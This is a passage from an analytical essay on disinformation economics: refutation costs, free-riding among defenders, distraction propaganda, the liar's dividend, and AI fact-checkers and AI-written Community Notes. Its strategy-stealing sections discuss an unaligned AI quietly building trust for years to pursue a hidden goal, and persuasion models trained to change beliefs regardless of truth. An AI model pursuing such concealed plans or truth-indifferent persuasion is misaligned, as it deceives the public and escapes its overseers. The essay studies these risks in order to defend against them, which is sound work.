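The 99,000 dollars in these examples belongs to 99 groups with 1,000 dollars each. If each group had to research and publish refutations for its own members only, it would have the same coverage as the equal group in the table, which is 10% at $k = 10$. Dividing a majority into copies of its opponent, as Taylor's proof does, would then gain the majority nothing.

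The majority reaches full coverage only because a published refutation can serve every group. Split among the majority's groups, the total cost of $10,000 comes to about $101 each. The shared information environment that lets one attacker reach everybody also lets defenders share the cost of refutations.

Sharing works best when the groups coordinate. If each group instead picks posts to refute at random, though everyone can read the refutations, much of the work is duplicated. At $k = 10$, each group answers 100 posts, and it is very unlikely that any of the 1,000 goes unanswered. But the 99 groups spend 99,000 dollars on work that a coordinated effort could do for 10,000, and the average post gets almost ten refutations. This duplication does more harm when money is tight. At $k = 99$, a coordinated majority can just afford to answer every post, while groups choosing at random would miss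 about 37% of them. Unlike in Taylor's proof, the majority can lose coverage by failing to coordinate.

Groups may also be able to share only part of a refutation. Evidence about a town's water supply is the same for everyone, but a parents' group, a church and a political party may each want to hear it from someone they trust. Suppose that nine of the ten dollars pay for finding the evidence and one pays for delivering it to a single group. Reaching all 99 groups then costs 108 dollars per post, and the majority can't quite answer every post even if it spends all its money. The attacker's costs may rise in a similar way if a lie needs a different version for each group, though many lies spread without one.

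### Who pays for the checking

Groups can save money by sharing refutations, but they can lose that saving if each leaves the work to another. Suppose a refutation costs ten dollars and is worth one dollar to each of the 99 groups. Together they would gain 99 dollars for ten, but a group acting alone would pay ten dollars to gain one. If each group considers only its own interest, none pays, and coverage is zero despite the majority's large advantage. This is a reason to expect $D$, which measures what defenders commit, to be far below what they own.

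Refutations are more likely to be paid for when some groups have more at stake than others. If 20 of the groups merged, the merged group would gain 20 dollars from each refutation and would pay the ten dollars by itself, while the other 79 would benefit without paying. In the Eastmere case, the hospital would probably pay, because it has the most to lose from the rumour. This works only while refutations are fairly cheap. If each one cost 50 dollars, even the merged group would stop paying, although a refutation would still be worth 99 dollars to everyone together.

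The same problem appears among individuals in the model by Merlino and colleagues. Half the population leans towards the truth and half towards the rumour. When people first hear a message, they decide how much effort to put into checking it. A successful check reveals the truth, and anyone whose check fails follows their original leaning. Both groups then pass on their opinions. When deciding how hard to check, people consider their own chance of being wrong, but not the people they will later inform or mislead.

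At any positive cost of checking, some checks fail and the rumour survives. Above a certain cost, nobody checks at all. The following figures use one of Merlino and colleagues' functions for the success of a check, and assume that people are 80% confident in their leaning, meet both groups equally often, and value being right at 1. If a unit of checking effort costs 0.125, the truth is four times as common as the rumour. At a cost of 0.15, it is about 2.7 times as common. At 0.2, which is 60% above the first cost, checking stops and the two are equally common. Equality is the rumour's best outcome here only because the model assumes that half of the population leans towards the truth.

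People in the model also check more when rumours are more common. Merlino and colleagues added partisans, who never check and always repeat what they already believe. Everyone else responded by checking more, and the balance between truth and rumour among them stayed the same. In a version where people have weak leanings and believe the first message they hear, checking makes the rumour rarer until people no longer find checking worthwhile and stop.

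Merlino and colleagues concluded that making checking easier has a lasting effect on the balance, but a temporary burst of true messages does not. They contrasted the "disputed" labels that Facebook dropped in 2017 with links to articles disputing a post, which save readers some work. But their model contains only one rumour, and they acknowledge that it leaves out malicious people who keep inventing new ones. A defender facing such an attacker would have to repeat the checking for each new claim, so the model is probably too optimistic for the contests discussed here.

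Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, made the opposite assumption about how people affect one another. In their model, checking is more productive when the people around you check too, so effort encourages effort. They allow for AI-generated content by assuming that it makes checking less rewarding as it becomes more common or less accurate. Each person's payoff from effort $a_i$ is

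$$\theta a_i + \phi a_i \sum_j w_{ij} a_j - \frac{c}{2}a_i^2 - \lambda \mu q a_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the value of accuracy, $\phi$ is the strength of the encouragement, $w_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$, and $c$ sets the cost of effort. The last term is the drag from AI content, which grows with its prevalence $\mu$ and its inaccuracy $q$.

Bos and Bosi assume that everyone has the same total attention to give, so the influences on each person add up to the same number, $\alpha$. The equilibrium is then simple, with everybody choosing the effort

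$$a = \frac{\theta - \lambda\mu q}{c - \phi\alpha}.$$

If $\theta$ and $c$ are both 1 and there is no AI content, a person with no encouragement from others chooses an effort of 1. When people encourage one another and $\phi\alpha = 0.5$, each chooses 2. An AI drag of 0.2 would lower the isolated person's effort by 0.2, but it would lower each person's effort by 0.4 in the group. Encouragement therefore increases checking but also makes it more sensitive to bad conditions. Checking still falls short of the best level for the group, because people ignore how their effort benefits the wider system.

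The better assumption probably depends on the kind of checking. The habit of asking for a source may spread among friends, as Bos and Bosi suppose. But a second published refutation of the same post adds much less than the first, so a newsroom that sees a rival working on one has a reason not to write its own. Since the attacker's falsehoods are usually new and somebody has to do the first check, free-riding seems the safer assumption for this labor-intensive part of the work. Neither paper tests its assumption on data.

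Bos and Bosi's larger model also shows how a small drop in checking can have a large effect. Leaving AI content aside, errors grow by a factor $\alpha$ each time they circulate, and checking and forgetting remove a fraction $\delta$ of them. If $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $\delta$ is 40%, each round leaves 90% as many errors as the last, and they die out. If people leave a little more of the checking to others and $\delta$ falls to 30%, each round leaves 105% as many, and the errors keep growing.

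## What it would mean for defenders to copy an attacker

According to premise 5, defenders can't adopt the attacker's method without defeating their own aim. Whether that is right depends on what they copy. They might copy the attacker's lies, copy only the tools of mass persuasion and use them for true claims, or copy nothing and stop the attacker instead.

### Answering lies with lies

Suppose Eastmere has ten groups with equal resources, and one of them spreads the story that the new disinfectant doubled children's asthma admissions. The other nine copy its method. One falsely claims that a bottled-water company planted the rumour, another blames a school boiler, a third blames a secret landfill, and the rest make up stories of their own. Each of the ten stories convinces a tenth of the town. The nine groups have kept 90% of the persuasive power, as Taylor's theorem implies, but nobody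 in Eastmere believes the hospital's records, which show that admissions barely changed.

Premise 5 is less secure if the nine groups lie in support of the truth. They could forge a letter in which a famous professor confirms that admissions did not double. Parents who trusted it would hold a correct belief for a bad reason, and the forgery might take less work than publishing the records. But if somebody exposed it, the original rumour would look more credible than before, and parents would have reason to doubt the hospital's next true statement. A defender who cares about one belief for one week might accept that risk, but one who wants people to keep believing true things for years has more to lose from every forgery.

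A moral objection would also apply, even if the forgeries worked. In a talk described in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Christopher Paul, who studied Russian propaganda at the American research organisation, said that replying with disinformation would violate American values.

### Mass persuasion for true claims only

A defender could instead run thousands of AI conversations, as an attacker might, but let the AI assert only what is true. This avoids the damage that lying does, but it copies the attacker only partially. The attacker can say anything, including true things that mislead when quoted selectively, so it can imitate any honest campaign. The defender can't imitate a campaign that promises certainty where there is none or tells each audience a different story. The defender's possible actions are therefore a subset of the attacker's, so the symmetry in Taylor's proof is missing.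 The defender can overcome this disadvantage only if true claims persuade better than false ones, or if there is so much good evidence for the truth that the restriction hardly matters.

The defender must also find out what is true before saying it. If a message costs one dollar to write and deliver, and checking a claim costs $v$ dollars, then a claim used in $n$ messages costs $1 + v/n$ dollars per message. With $v = 500$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is $1.50, so checking adds only 50% to the price. If every reader raises a different question that needs its own check, each message costs $501. Honest mass persuasion is therefore affordable on settled subjects, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but expensive on a new rumour.

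In a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna asked whether people should worry about AI that gives genuine reasons and evidence for conclusions its makers endorse, such as support for vaccination or foreign aid. He thought they should, because whoever can afford to build such a system can easily use it on a huge scale, and a few powerful actors might come to dominate the arguments a society draws on. This partly supports a strategy-stealing argument. If persuasion depends on the quantity of messages, and quantity depends on money, then a majority with 99% of the money can buy most of the messages. But the conclusions that makers endorse may still be wrong, and if one or two companies supplied most of the honest arguments, their mistakes would reach everyone at once.

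### Copying a strategy that nobody understands

Both kinds of copying assume that defenders know what the attacker is doing. Wei Dai doubted this in his comments on Christiano's essay. An unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people cannot observe or understand, and an AI that serves those people's immediate wishes would have no reason to match it. In an information contest, an attacker might run a thousand friendly accounts that share recipes in parents' groups for two years and mention the hospital only in the third. A defender watching for false claims would find none during the first two years.

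Christiano answered this objection by saying that defenders would copy the procedure for finding plans, not the plan itself. If trusted accounts are valuable, a capable AI working for the defenders should discover that and start building trust too. Wei Dai replied that the procedures differ, because the unaligned AI plans towards a fixed final goal and the defenders' AI has none. Christiano agreed that this was the point at issue, because the assumption is that good plans for a fixed goal can be translated into plans for gaining flexible influence.

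Wei Dai then asked what happens if the user fails to see that some resource, such as a reputation, is valuable. Christiano thought the user and the AI needed to understand only the general argument that if others seem to be gathering more useful things, they should gather those things themselves. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A person can know that the program is taking better positions and still be unable to take them, except by handing every decision to a program of their own. The exchange did not settle the matter, but the chess comparison seems the stronger argument where trust is concerned, because someone who learns in the third year that trusted accounts matter cannot go back and post two years of recipes.

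Another commenter's objection was entirely about timing. If two gunfighters are equally fast and one realizes that shooting first wins, it is too late for the other to copy that strategy. Someone replied that strategy-stealing means only that an equally good strategy was available from the start. That is correct, but it helps defenders only if they can act before they see the attack. In Paul's account, the first version of a story that people accept is hard to dislodge, and an attacker who invents the story always knows the subject in advance.

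### Training for persuasion and training for truth

Christiano's reply also requires that the procedure for finding strategies work as well for defenders as for attackers. Lukas Finnveden gave a reason to doubt this in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), observing that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

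An attacker can train a model to persuade by having it write many messages, asking readers before and after how strongly they believe a claim, and rewarding the messages that changed their belief most. Nobody has to know whether the claim is true, so a defender who copies this procedure exactly gets a model that is good at persuading people of anything. To get a model that persuades people only of true things, the defender must also check whether each claim is true, which may take days. Finnveden expected the same problem wherever success is hard to measure, so that people could end up using AI's full abilities for easily measured goals and much less of them for the rest.

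A defender can partly avoid this problem by training on settled questions, which already have truth labels, and hoping that the skill carries over to new ones. Finnveden proposed experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to verify. He also hoped that people could learn to distrust an AI's unsupported assertions but believe those backed by an argument broken into parts, some of which they had checked. To detect misleading systems, he suggested testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. This test could also serve as a training signal, but it still needs questions with known answers. These arguments all concern incentives and methods, and experiments would have to measure how large the gap is in practice.

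### Stopping the attacker

When a majority simply stops a minority, as Christiano suggested, it can spend far less than it would on refutation. At $k = 10$, refuting 1,000 one-dollar posts costs 10,000 dollars, and refuting 100,000 costs a million. If finding and stopping the author costs 3,000 dollars, it costs that much in both cases, regardless of $k$.

But the majority must first agree on who is spreading the falsehoods, which an attacker can mislead people about, and it must have the power to act. A minority usually can't stop a majority, so the method favours the stronger side, whether or not that side is right. Paul said that barring access to channels, like disinformation, would violate American values. Stopping an attacker also doesn't refute premise 5, because the majority hasn't copied anything. If stopping the attacker worked, it would refute premise 6 instead.

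### Attackers who need only distraction or doubt

Falsehoods take less work to produce than to refute, and attackers may also have an easier goal. Defenders want people to converge on the truth, while some attackers are satisfied if people get distracted or give up on finding it.

The clearest case of distraction comes from China, where the government has writers known as the "50c party", after a rumoured payment per post, pose as ordinary citizens on social media. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, examined leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people, and extracted 43,757 such posts. Most praised the country, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and the posts came in coordinated bursts around events that might lead to protests. Almost none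 argued with anyone, although journalists and many scholars had believed that the 50c party argued with the government's critics.

King and colleagues estimated a national total of 448 million posts a year, assuming that people elsewhere posted at similar rates. More than half of these appeared on government websites. The other 212 million made up less than 1% of the about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, so timing must have mattered more than volume. King and colleagues favour the explanation that arguing with people seldom ends an argument, while changing the subject often does. They could not measure how well the distraction worked, and they describe its purpose as an inference.

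A fact-checker would find very little to refute in these posts. A slogan about revolutionary heroes may contain no false claim, and the deception is about who wrote it. The cost ratio is therefore undefined for most of the posts. Citizens also can't respond as Christiano's majority would, because the government that is distracting them also runs the censorship.

Defenders could copy distraction in a limited way. The Eastmere hospital might say nothing about disinfectant and announce a new asthma clinic, which would give parents something else to discuss. Fewer people would hear the rumour, but those who already believed it would still believe it. The council would have used the same method if it had really been hiding something about the water.

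Paul described Russian propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood" with four features: great volume across many channels, speed and continuity, no commitment to reality, and no commitment to consistency. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, propagandists put out many rival explanations to see which would catch on. Contradicting itself doesn't hurt an attacker that only needs to cause confusion, though it would hurt one that needs people to believe a particular story.

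Suppose a reader gives the true explanation of an event a probability of 40% and each of five invented ones 12%. Each invention seems unlikely, but together they make the reader think the true explanation is probably wrong. Assume that when a defender refutes one invention, its probability is divided among the remaining explanations in proportion to their probabilities. Refuting one invention raises the truth to 45%, refuting two raises it to 53%, and refuting four raises it to 77%. A defender who wants the reader to be 90% sure has to refute all five, and the attacker can then invent a sixth.

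Paul also feared a more general effect, that people would discount the few trustworthy sources if most sources deserved distrust. As he put it, "a falling tide sinks all boats". A person caught doing something wrong can exploit such doubt by calling the real evidence fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Lawyers for Tesla argued that a court should not use recordings of Elon Musk's past remarks on self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of a real person. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites that case along with older ones, including that of a Spanish foreign minister who dismissed photos of police violence in Catalonia as fake.

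If a voter thinks that 1% of damaging recordings are fabricated, they will consider a new one 99% likely to be real. If they think 30% are fabricated, they will consider it 70% likely to be real, and a voter who wants to be 90% sure before abandoning a politician will not abandon one at 70%. This doubt protects the politician without anyone having to fabricate anything about that recording. A denial takes one sentence, and an innocent person would use the same sentence to deny a forgery.

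Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. A politician who falsely calls a report misinformation can hope to make people unsure what is true or to rally supporters against a supposed smear. In the experiments, both kinds of claim raised support for politicians after a scandal across partisan groups, and worked better than staying silent or apologising. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and in a further experiment fact-checking could remove the gain.

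The denials also did not reduce general trust in the media. This counts against the idea that each false alarm slightly reduces that trust, though a survey experiment can hardly reproduce the effects of years of continuous propaganda. The result for video may be the least likely to last, because an early version of the paper appeared in 2023, when viewers had seen far fewer convincing fakes than they have by late 2026.

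### When some views spread more easily

A third advantage would exist if some views were simply easier to persuade people of. Christiano called this asymmetric persuasion, the sixth of his eleven ways for strategy-stealing to fail, and credited Wei Dai with emphasising it. His example is an ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", which may be easier to spread than a subtler set of values. People who hold the simple view can gain influence by persuasion, and people with other values cannot copy them, because the method works only for that message. (Finnveden uses the same phrase for something else, the difference between an AI's ability to persuade people of true things and its ability to persuade them of anything.)

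The ideology in Christiano's example has an advantage because it is simple. It is not false, and facts can be simple too. "The water is making children ill" is easier to pass on than "admissions rose from 31 to 33, and a small effect is possible", but "the hospital checked, and it isn't true" is as short as the rumour. So simplicity could favour either side in a dispute about facts.

Christiano said that arguments he would not endorse had partly shaped his own views, which made him more sympathetic to future people influenced by sophisticated arguments. But if someone could search by brute force through possible arguments until one convinced people to maximise the complexity of the future, he would not conclude that their decision was probably fine.

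His fifth failure concerns the people whom AI serves. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul Christiano wants. An attacker can redirect the AI by changing what he wants, without damaging it or harming him. Defenders can't do the same to an AI that pursues a fixed goal, because that goal doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A fact-checking AI could have the same weakness if it relied on its users' judgement of which sources are credible, since an attacker could manipulate the users instead of the software.

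Christiano thought that people could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. They might not be willing to do this. Most people would be fairly happy to keep physically away from something dangerous, but they would find it much harder to lose contact with other people. Withdrawal also makes it harder to defend shared beliefs. A group of parents who leave Eastmere's forums for a vetted newsletter will stop seeing the rumour, but they can no longer correct neighbours who believe it. The town would then be divided, which may be what the attacker wanted.

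### If refuting cost no more than lying

The cost asymmetry disappears by definition if $k$ falls to 1. In the contest formula, a 99% majority then gets 99% of the attention, and a group the same size as its opponent gets half. Finnveden's measurement gap would also narrow, because easy verification would supply most of the truth labels that honest training needs.

Differences in persuasiveness would remain. If a dollar spent on the false claim moved people twice as much as a dollar spent on the true one, a group defending the true claim that was equal to the attackers would get a third of the influence. The 99% majority would still get 98%, so a handicap of this size would matter much only to a group without a large majority. The weakness Christiano described in his fifth failure would also remain, since it depends on whose minds can be changed, not on the cost of an answer.

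The difference in goals would also remain, at least where corrections only partly work. In the example with five invented explanations, a defender with the attacker's resources could now answer each one once. If an answer halves an invention's probability relative to the truth, the probability of the true explanation rises from 40% to 57%, which would still leave enough doubt to satisfy an attacker who wanted confusion. Even if every further answer halved it again, which is a generous assumption, the defender would need four answers to each invention to make the reader 90% sure of the truth. That is 20 refutations against five falsehoods, the same burden as if each refutation took four times the resources of a falsehood. Defenders could easily manage this if they were a 99% majority, but not if they only matched the attackers in number.

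Some attackers have a harder goal than the defenders. A fraudster selling a fake asthma cure needs parents to be confident enough to buy it, while the hospital only has to make them hesitate.

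## Whether AI makes checking as cheap as generating

AI lowers costs for both attackers and defenders. The same model can write a false story for an attacker and search for evidence against it for a defender, and both pay less when the price of using it falls. If every cost on both sides fell by the same factor, the cost ratio $k$ would not change. That would satisfy premise 3, which requires only that AI widen the gap or leave it open. Whether the gap widens depends on how much of each side's work is hard to automate.

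Suppose that producing a falsehood costs 100 dollars and refuting it costs 1,000, so $k$ is 10. AI can produce the falsehood by itself but can do only 900 dollars' worth of the refutation. The other 100 dollars pays for a person to telephone a hospital and put their name to the answer. If AI makes everything it can do a thousand times cheaper, the falsehood costs 10 cents. The refutation costs 90 cents for AI plus the same 100 dollars for the person, so $k$ rises to about 1,000. If AI could do all of the refutation, the refutation would cost one dollar and $k$ would still be 10.

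More generally, let a falsehood cost $p$, and let a refutation cost $a$ for the part that AI can do and $h$ for the part that it can't. If AI divides the cost of its work by $m$, then

$$k = \frac{h + a/m}{p/m} = \frac{a}{p} + m\,\frac{h}{p}.$$

With the numbers above, $k = 9 + m$. As long as $h$ is above zero, every further fall in the price of AI raises $k$, because the falsehood gets cheaper and the person's time does not. Attackers may also have costs that AI doesn't reduce. If one of the original 100 dollars pays for something AI can't supply, such as a verified account, the falsehood still costs about 1.10 dollars after the fall in prices. Then $k$ is about 92, and it can never exceed 100 however far the price of AI falls. This is why some proposed defences charge senders.

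A higher $k$ does not always leave the public worse defended. An attacker with 1,000 dollars could once afford ten of these falsehoods and can now afford 10,000. A 99% majority with 99,000 dollars can answer about a tenth of those. But if readers still notice only ten, answering those ten costs about 1,009 dollars, down from 10,000. When attention limits how many falsehoods matter, the defender's costs matter more than the ratio.

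### How an AI fact-checker works

An AI fact-checker follows roughly the same steps as a human one. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes a design in which a separate AI agent carries out each step. The first agent would split the Eastmere post about asthma into separately testable claims. A second would write search queries for each claim. A third would run the searches and pick out credible evidence, such as the council's notice about the new disinfectant. The last would weigh the evidence, give a verdict and explain it.

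Google DeepMind's SAFE, an early system of this kind from 2024, splits a chatbot's long answer into individual facts and looks each one up. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared it with human annotators who could use the whole internet. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, and checking each answer took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents. A newer method agreed 89% of the time at less than a seventh of the cost, running one search per fact instead of five.

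Rumours are harder to check than a chatbot's statements about well-known subjects. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) tested AI checkers on 491 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The checkers had to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting or cherry-picked". Chen and colleagues also gave the models written procedures, taken from the news agency Agence France-Presse's published guidelines for its own fact-checkers, on matters such as whether two sources are independent. With these procedures, the checkers chose the correct label 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A small model with the procedures did better than a larger one without them and cost about 61% less.

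Most of the improvement came from better searching. Earlier systems scored between 54% and 73% when they had to find their own evidence, and above 81% when researchers gave them evidence selected by people. Finding evidence also takes human fact-checkers the most time. Searching was easier in Chen and colleagues' main test than it would be for a new rumour, because each claim came with a collection of documents that included the evidence needed to settle it.

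A checker can also reach the right verdict without finding the evidence to justify it. The 2025 AVeriTeC contest counted a verdict only if the system had also retrieved adequate evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 33% on 1,000 unseen claims, taking 54 seconds per claim (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The rules limited entrants to modest hardware and one minute per claim, and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) cautions that stronger systems exist outside those limits. Still, this scoring is closer to what refutation requires than scoring verdicts alone, because a doubtful reader has little reason to accept a verdict without evidence.

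AI models don't give a verdict on every claim. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Those models are now old, and a newer one might decline less often. A person still has to check any claims the model declines, which takes as much work as it did before.

Many people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzes 1.67 million requests that X users made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly rather than through X did about as well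 as the humans.

### The price of an automated check

*ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the cost of an automated check at about one cent per claim with small models and three cents with GPT-4o and web search. Comparing this with the cost of producing falsehoods requires measuring both costs on the same material, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *VEX-Bench*. They had seven AI models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance, then had an AI agent with web search check them.

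An average article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, so $k$ was 12.4. It ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive writer, to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, which wrote an article for 0.13 cents.

Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Even with free searches, the checks would have cost 6.4 cents, more than four times as much as the writing. A model can write an article from a short prompt, but a checker has to process the article, everything it retrieves and its own reasoning about both. This part of the gap involves no human labour, so cheaper models alone will not close it. Fewer or cheaper searches might narrow it.

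The highest ratios arise partly because Huang and colleagues used one mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for every check, even on articles written by much cheaper models. A defender could use a cheap model too, but the search fees alone came to more than 14 cents for each of Grok's articles, over 100 times what the article cost to write.

Eighteen cents is about a ten-thousandth of the $1,790 per piece that Facebook paid Full Fact in 2019, but it buys much less work. The agent could search only public information, and it didn't call anyone or publish anything. It more often found too little evidence to judge an article's claims when the article seemed likely to need more effort. The ratio of 12.4 therefore covers verification but not the work of persuading people who believed the article.

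### AI-written Community Notes

X is running the largest public trial of AI checking. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but people still do all the rating.

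In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the team that runs the programme, describe how AI writers contribute to Community Notes. An AI writer receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking, for example, whether a post is true. Raters see none of its work until its 50 most recent trial notes have passed automatic tests for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, X limits how many notes it can write each day based on a score, which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they rejected, divided by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

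The team's own system, the Community Writer, first predicts which posts might earn a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and each draft several candidate notes per post, and other models reject weak drafts. After a note is published, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so human and AI writers each seem to reach posts that the other misses, though some volunteers may have decided not to write because an AI note was already there. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than before AI writers joined.

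AI writers also did better than humans in an outside analysis, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 notes that AI systems wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This comparison probably overstates AI's advantage, since AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged and lose their quota if they do badly, while volunteers can write about anything.

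In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. One model searched the web and X, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually arrived later, because the system had to wait for users to flag a post, so they collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had the higher average score.

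Centrist raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones by about ten percentage points, but right-leaning raters showed almost no preference. Raters said the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language, but were also more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke. These ratings don't directly measure accuracy, since raters can find a note helpful even if it is wrong. Among the less favourable ratings, people marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

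### When human reviewers become the bottleneck

AI made the notes faster to write, but volunteers still had to judge them, so verdicts did not come much sooner. R Street Institute found that a typical AI note received its first verdict after 6.0 hours, compared with 6.3 hours for a typical human note.

The volunteers' time can be roughly priced. X collected 304 ratings of AI notes for every AI note it displayed, and 908 ratings of human notes for every human note it displayed. R Street Institute assumed that a rating takes 1.5 minutes and that an hour of a volunteer's time is worth 15 dollars. On those assumptions, each displayed AI note took 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, worth 114 dollars. That is close to the invented 100 dollars in the illustration above, and far more than the few cents that writing the note may have cost.

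Much of that attention was probably unnecessary. X can display a note once it has about ten ratings, which would take 15 minutes of raters' time, worth $3.75. The average is higher because it includes ratings of notes that failed, and because notes on popular posts attract far more ratings than they need. Allocating raters' attention better could therefore save much of their time without removing people from the decision.

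At present, though, most notes remain undecided. People and AI systems together wrote about 424,000 notes in the seven months, and volunteers supplied some 34 million ratings, but 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes still had no verdict. Some had enough ratings but support from only one political side. Another 7,040 AI notes needed only more raters, and R Street Institute projected that about 6,200 of these would have been displayed with enough ratings.

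X responded with the quotas, filters and early deletions that Miller and colleagues describe. These measures seem to work, since the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of the ratings. But like attackers' AI, defenders' AI can waste human attention. In R Street Institute's data, volunteers marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which took about 6,900 hours.

The supply of volunteers may also be shrinking. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou about Community Notes on X. The paper found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend within three months of Grok's arrival on the platform. Perhaps people who can ask a chatbot see less reason to volunteer, in which case automating part of the defence leaves fewer people for the work that still needs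 them.

Courts have no crowd of volunteers to share the reviewing. Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect material by November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). Many of these errors may be closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to lies, if the lawyers didn't look at what the AI had produced. Refuting one invented citation is easy, because a clerk can search the official records and find that the case doesn't exist. Most of the time goes into looking up the genuine citations too. Suppose each filing cites 30 cases, each takes two minutes to look up, and one filing in 50 contains an invention. A clerk would spend an average of 50 hours on lookups for each invention found. Software could do nearly all of this work because the records are public and fairly complete, so automation should favour the checker here.

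### Events with no evidence online

An AI checker looking into the Eastmere rumour could search for hours and find only the rumour and people asking whether it was true. It can't confirm or refute the rumour until the hospital publishes its figures.

Wars produce many such claims at once. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok as false reports of strikes and recycled footage spread. Indicator thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but advises against trusting its answer on any single piece of fast-moving news or image of a conflict. Miller and colleagues found that human note writers do well on fast-changing topics.

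AI checkers also depend on people who investigate such events first. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes answered correctly by citing professional fact-checkers. One was Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that published 92 checks and investigations in under six weeks. AI note writers also rely on such work, and often cite Reuters, Snopes and Agence France-Presse. The few cents that an automated check costs do not include what these organisations spent. If more of them close, as some did in 2025, automated checks will still cost a few cents but will have less reporting to draw on.

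Technical claims may need an expert to check them even when all the evidence is public. *DeepFact* (2026), a test set for checking the claims in AI-written research reports, took more than 400 hours of expert work to build. Most of that time went into the first careful verification, and later rounds took less work as the experts grew familiar with the material. In this case, a new claim takes people a lot of work to check, but they don't have to repeat that work each time somebody repeats the claim.

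### Attackers can discard their failures

An attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a lie and discard nineteen, but a fact-checker has to stand by every verdict they publish. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an essay on computer security, argues that a model's inconsistency lets attackers explore more options without extra effort, while it causes false alarms and lost trust for defenders. The essay gives examples but no measurements. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, also expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, though they think it may eventually give more people access to good defences.

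If an attacker uses a model to write twenty drafts, each with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. If a checker uses the same model to reach twenty verdicts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, there is also a 64% chance of at least one error, which would embarrass the checker.

The problem is worse for a checker that scans everything. Suppose it classifies both true and false posts correctly 95% of the time, and that 100 of 10,000 posts are false. It catches 95 of the false posts but also flags 495 true ones, so about five in six of its warnings are mistaken. Someone has to review all 590 warnings to find the 95 falsehoods. Community Notes avoids part of this problem by starting from posts that users have flagged, where falsehoods are more common, but this adds delay.

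Real checkers still make such errors. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that one of the most prolific AI note writers wrongly corrected a genuine video of a "No Kings" protest. Models can also misstate evidence they are given. *GauntletScore* notes that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a test of whether they add unsupported claims when summarising a document, and that newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

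Any such error does more harm when a few AI accounts write many of the notes. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. A flaw in one of these systems could affect thousands of notes, whereas a volunteer with a mistaken belief about vaccines affects only a few. Human raters would have to notice the flaw, and they might share the same mistaken belief.

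### Attackers can plant the evidence

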